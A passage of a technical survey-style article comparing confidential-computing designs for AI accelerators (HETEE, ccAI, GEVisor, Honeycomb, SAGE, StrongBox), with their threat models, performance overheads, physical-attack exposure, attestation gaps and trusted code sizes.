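1. The controller disconnects an accelerator from the host and resets it or wipes its storage.
2. The renter checks the controller's attestation, then encrypts and signs the code and data.
3. The host places the encrypted task in a queue in memory.
4. The controller fetches the task, checks and decrypts it, and runs it on the accelerator.
5. The controller returns the result in encrypted form. It can then give the accelerator back to the host.

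The host handles only ciphertext, so its processor needs no confidential-computing features. An adversary who controls the host can still observe how long a task takes and how often encrypted data arrives. On the prototype, throughput fell by 12.34% for inference and 9.87% for training.

HETEE is inconvenient to adopt. The ccAI paper points out that applications have to use special functions to submit their work, and that many servers lack the PCIe switching HETEE needs.

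### ccAI: filtering each packet

ccAI leaves the application and driver in an ordinary confidential VM and puts a smaller controller between the accelerator and the server's PCIe bus. The prototype controller is an FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable circuits. It examines each packet's type, sender, destination and address, and applies one of four rules:

| Packet | What the controller does |
|---|---|
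| Anything from an unauthorised sender | Blocks it |
| Weights, prompts and results | Encrypts or decrypts the data and checks its integrity |
| Commands, register writes and non-secret code | Checks integrity, and checks that settings such as the page-table register are safe |
| Interrupts and status reads | Passes them on unchanged |

To send data to the accelerator, the driver requests a copy as usual. The controller writes the address and size of the transfer to a buffer in the VM's memory. A small kernel module in the VM, the Adaptor, reads them, encrypts the data and puts it in a staging buffer. The controller then reads the ciphertext, verifies and decrypts it, and forwards the plaintext to the accelerator over a short internal PCIe link. Results take the same route in reverse.

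Because neither the application nor the driver has to change, the ccAI prototype could work with three NVIDIA GPUs, an Enflame GPU and a Tenstorrent neural-network processor. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on an A100, responses took 0.05 to 5.67% longer, and the delay before the first token grew by up to 6.1%. The VM and the controller exchange messages in batches, and the VM encrypts data with the processor's AES instructions on several threads. Together, these optimisations cut response times by about 89% compared with a version of ccAI without them.

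Wang and colleagues compare these results with a slowdown of more than 20% on an H100, but they took that figure from other studies. Tuned software on NVIDIA's newer B200 lost only about 3% of its performance, so ccAI's apparent advantage may come from the choice of software and workload.

### The unencrypted link inside the box

HETEE and ccAI both send plaintext over the last stretch of PCIe, between the controller and the accelerator. A bus analyser there would record the same kind of traffic that the Hermes attack used to rebuild neural networks.

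ccAI's only defence against physical tampering is to seal the controller, the accelerator and the link between them in a chassis with pressure and temperature sensors. A security chip reads the sensors periodically and includes their status in the attestation report, so the renter has to request new reports during a long job to find out about a break-in. A technician who could open the chassis without disturbing the sensors, or feed false readings to the chip, would get the weights and every prompt.

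### GEVisor: a hypervisor small enough to verify

*Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor* (Wu, Tian and Kim, 2023) describes a design that uses no new hardware. A hypervisor of about 3,800 lines of code runs beneath the host's operating system. The renter's program and the GPU runtime run in an SGX enclave, while the ordinary GPU driver stays outside and is untrusted.

SGX doesn't protect communication with devices, so GEVisor guards the memory used for it. The enclave passes GEVisor the locations of its command and DMA buffers. GEVisor looks up their physical addresses itself and sets the nested page tables so that only the processor core running the enclave can reach them. The enclave then copies its data into the DMA buffer in plaintext, and the GPU fetches it. If the driver or operating system tries to read the buffer, GEVisor triggers a fault that ends the offending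 process. GEVisor also removes the core's access whenever the enclave pauses.

The hypervisor's small size made formal verification possible. Wu and colleagues proved that, in their model of the design, a hostile driver cannot learn or influence the enclave's exchanges with the GPU. They checked the code with an automated tool, except for a loop that searches the page tables, which they inspected by hand.

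The reported average overhead for nine image-recognition models is 13.1%, but the baseline was already running in an enclave. The total time for the nine models was 260 seconds, 54% more than the 169 seconds on an unprotected GPU.

GEVisor doesn't encrypt data on its way to the GPU, so a PCIe tap defeats it. Its security also depends on the boot firmware and system management mode, both of which a hostile operator controls. Wu and colleagues exclude physical attacks and assume a cooperative cloud provider. Their design suits a renter who worries about intruders in the host's operating system, but not one who distrusts the operator.

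### Honeycomb: checking programs before they run

*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) lets several renters share one AMD GPU by proving that their programs can't access each other's memory. A validator checks which addresses each compiled GPU kernel could access.

Suppose a kernel runs 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread writes one four-byte number to an array. The kernel writes 128 × 256 × 4 = 131,072 bytes in total. The validator can't determine where the array will start, so it records the condition that the array must start at least 131,072 bytes before the end of the renter's private region. When the renter launches the kernel, a monitor checks the actual address against this condition. For a matrix multiplication, 41 such checks took about 0.04 microseconds.

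This method fails when an address depends on stored data, as in a[b[i]], where the program reads one array to find a position in another. The programmer must add a check that runs with the kernel. Neural networks mostly use memory in regular patterns, so an image classifier and the language model BERT needed no added checks. Training a small GPT model needed 44 checks, and validating all its kernels took 162 milliseconds.

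Honeycomb also has two monitors that remove the need to trust the GPU driver. One runs at the highest privilege level in the renter's confidential VM and controls kernel launches. The other runs beneath the driver in a separate VM and records who owns each page of GPU memory, much as Graviton's command processor does. Modelling how the GPU should start up also exposed five security bugs in AMD's driver, which its developers have since fixed.

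To transfer data, the monitor in the renter's VM encrypts it and puts it in a staging buffer. A trusted GPU kernel then brings it into device memory and decrypts it. This limited copies to 2.20 GB/s, compared with 10.63 GB/s without protection. Across 23 applications, running times ranged from 0.89 to 1.27 times normal. BERT took 2% longer.

An attacker on the PCIe link can send commands to the GPU's registers even when the data is encrypted, so Honeycomb needs a trusted path to the GPU. Mai and colleagues propose AMD's SEV-TIO for this, but it requires device support that older accelerators lack. For those accelerators, the server can instead lock the IOMMU and PCIe bridge settings at start-up, but this doesn't stop physical attacks unless the server can also detect tampering. The team ran its tests without SEV-SNP on the driver's VM, so the measurements don't cover the complete design.

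### SAGE: a test against the clock

SAGE checks an unmodified A100 without needing a secret key in the hardware. A verifier in an SGX enclave loads a test program onto the GPU and sends it random numbers. The program computes a checksum from these numbers and its own code. If the checksum is correct and arrives on time, the verifier accepts that the GPU is running the genuine program. The program then agrees on an encryption key with the verifier, checks the renter's GPU kernel and starts it. From then on, the GPU accepts only commands authenticated with that key, and data can cross the link encrypted.

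The time limit is meant to catch an altered program that cheats by computing the checksum from a clean copy of the original code. Redirecting reads to that copy takes extra instructions. The test already occupies the whole GPU and as many registers as possible, so the altered program would also have to move some values to slower memory, where an access takes about 30 clock cycles instead of 4.

Suppose the honest test takes 100 milliseconds and the limit is 101. A cheating program that needs 3% more time finishes in 103 and fails. If the attacker makes the GPU run 5% faster, the same program finishes in about 98 and passes.

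Ivanov and colleagues assume that the verifier knows the exact GPU model and clock speed, and that their timing test runs on the fastest GPU available. A hostile operator can change the clock speed or install a faster card, and the GPU has no hardware identity for the test to check. The operator might also forward the challenge to a faster GPU in another server, if the speed gained made up for the network delay. The verifier also needs a clock the host can't slow down.

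These assumptions limit SAGE to hosts whose hardware the renter already knows and trusts. Most of SAGE's overhead is at start-up, because the test finishes before the renter's kernel runs, though encrypting transfers takes time afterwards.

### The designs against three adversaries

The table compares the designs' protection against an attacker who controls the host's software, one who can also tap PCIe, and one who can attach an interposer to the host's memory.

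| Design | Hostile host software | Tap on PCIe | Interposer on host memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| HETEE | Sees ciphertext and timing | Sees ciphertext, unless the attacker gets inside the box | Sees ciphertext |
| ccAI | Sees ciphertext and timing, if the confidential VM holds | Can't read weights or prompts, unless the attacker gets inside the box | Can defeat it through the confidential VM |
| GEVisor | Could defeat it from system management mode | Reads everything | Reads the DMA buffers |
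| Honeycomb | Stopped, if the confidential VMs hold | Can defeat it without SEV-TIO or tamper detection | Can defeat it through the confidential VM |
| SAGE | Can defeat it through the driver or a faster clock | Sees ciphertext where the renter encrypts data | Can defeat it through the SGX enclave |

HETEE does best because the renter encrypts data for the controller rather than for the host's processor. An attacker using a technique such as DDRop would therefore gain nothing from the host's memory modules. The survey nevertheless lists HETEE among four designs with plaintext in host memory. That plaintext is presumably in the controller's own memory, which is inside the box.

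HETEE also requires the renter to trust the box's manufacturer more than the data centre's operator. If the operator builds the box, the renter has little reason to trust the seals.

### Accelerators that share the processor's memory

Phones and many small devices have an accelerator that shares memory with the processor. There is no PCIe link to tap, and the job's data doesn't have to be copied to separate device memory. But the operating system can normally access the shared memory.

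StrongBox protects Arm GPUs by using TrustZone, which divides a processor into a secure world and a normal one. It assigns the GPU to the secure world during a sensitive job, while a memory filter blocks access from the normal world. Wu and colleagues list its overhead as 4.7 to 15.26%. In their survey, Wang and colleagues count about 1,200 lines of code that StrongBox adds to the processor's most privileged firmware. The filter supports only a limited number of regions, each at least 32 KB, so it is poorly suited to a GPU that manages memory in smaller pages.

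StrongBox doesn't encrypt the shared memory, so an attacker who taps the memory chips can read the job's data. The survey also describes an attack on StrongBox and similar designs that leave the driver unprotected, in which the attacker loads malicious firmware onto a small processor in the accelerator and steals data from there.

### Missing encryption and attestation

The survey counts 30 designs as exposed to physical attack. Fourteen of them, including HETEE, ccAI and SAGE, leave the accelerator's on-board memory in plaintext, and 13 leave memory shared with the processor in plaintext.

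The true total may be higher. The survey groups Honeycomb with designs whose memory is inside the GPU package, and Mai and colleagues trust the memory for that reason, but their test card, the RX 6900 XT, has separate GDDR6 chips. Wu and colleagues make the same argument for GEVisor, which the survey doesn't cover, but tested it on a card with GDDR5.

Memory encryption can slow an accelerator, which gives designers a reason to leave it out. In the survey's simulations of accelerators with encrypted memory, preparing and exchanging the security data added 48 to 73% to the computing time before the first token.

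Attestation is missing even more often. Of the 44 accelerator models that researchers used in these designs, 34 have none. Only Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA have complete mechanisms, and only on certain products. A controller like ccAI's can prove its own identity, but it can verify most accelerators behind it only through their own firmware checks or a software test like SAGE's.

Some designs authenticate each command but not the order of the commands, so the survey recommends that the renter also sign the sequence.

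### How much code the renter has to trust

More trusted code generally means more places for a serious bug. The survey's counts show how much of it comes from ordinary GPU software:

| Software | Lines of code |
|---|---|
| AMD's ROCm compilers and runtime | 10 million |
| AMD's GPU driver in Linux | 5.0 million |
| NVIDIA's open-source kernel-mode driver | 1.4 million |
| The part of NVIDIA's driver that supports confidential mode | 9,612 |
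| Intel's TDX module | 35,000 |
| Honeycomb's additions to privileged software | About 22,000 |

Line counts from different papers are hard to compare. Mai and colleagues give 82,738 lines for Honeycomb because they include the runtime library of the Rust programming language. The ccAI paper reports adding only 3,100 lines to the VM, but that excludes the controller's circuits and the GPU driver, both of which the renter must also trust. With an NVIDIA GPU, ccAI therefore has nearly the same driver in its trusted computing base as NVIDIA's confidential mode.

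The privilege of trusted code matters as well as its length. Honeycomb removes a large driver from the trusted computing base, but it adds its checks to software that has more privilege than the VM's operating system, so a bug there could do more damage. The survey recommends moving such code to a separate confidential VM or an external controller.
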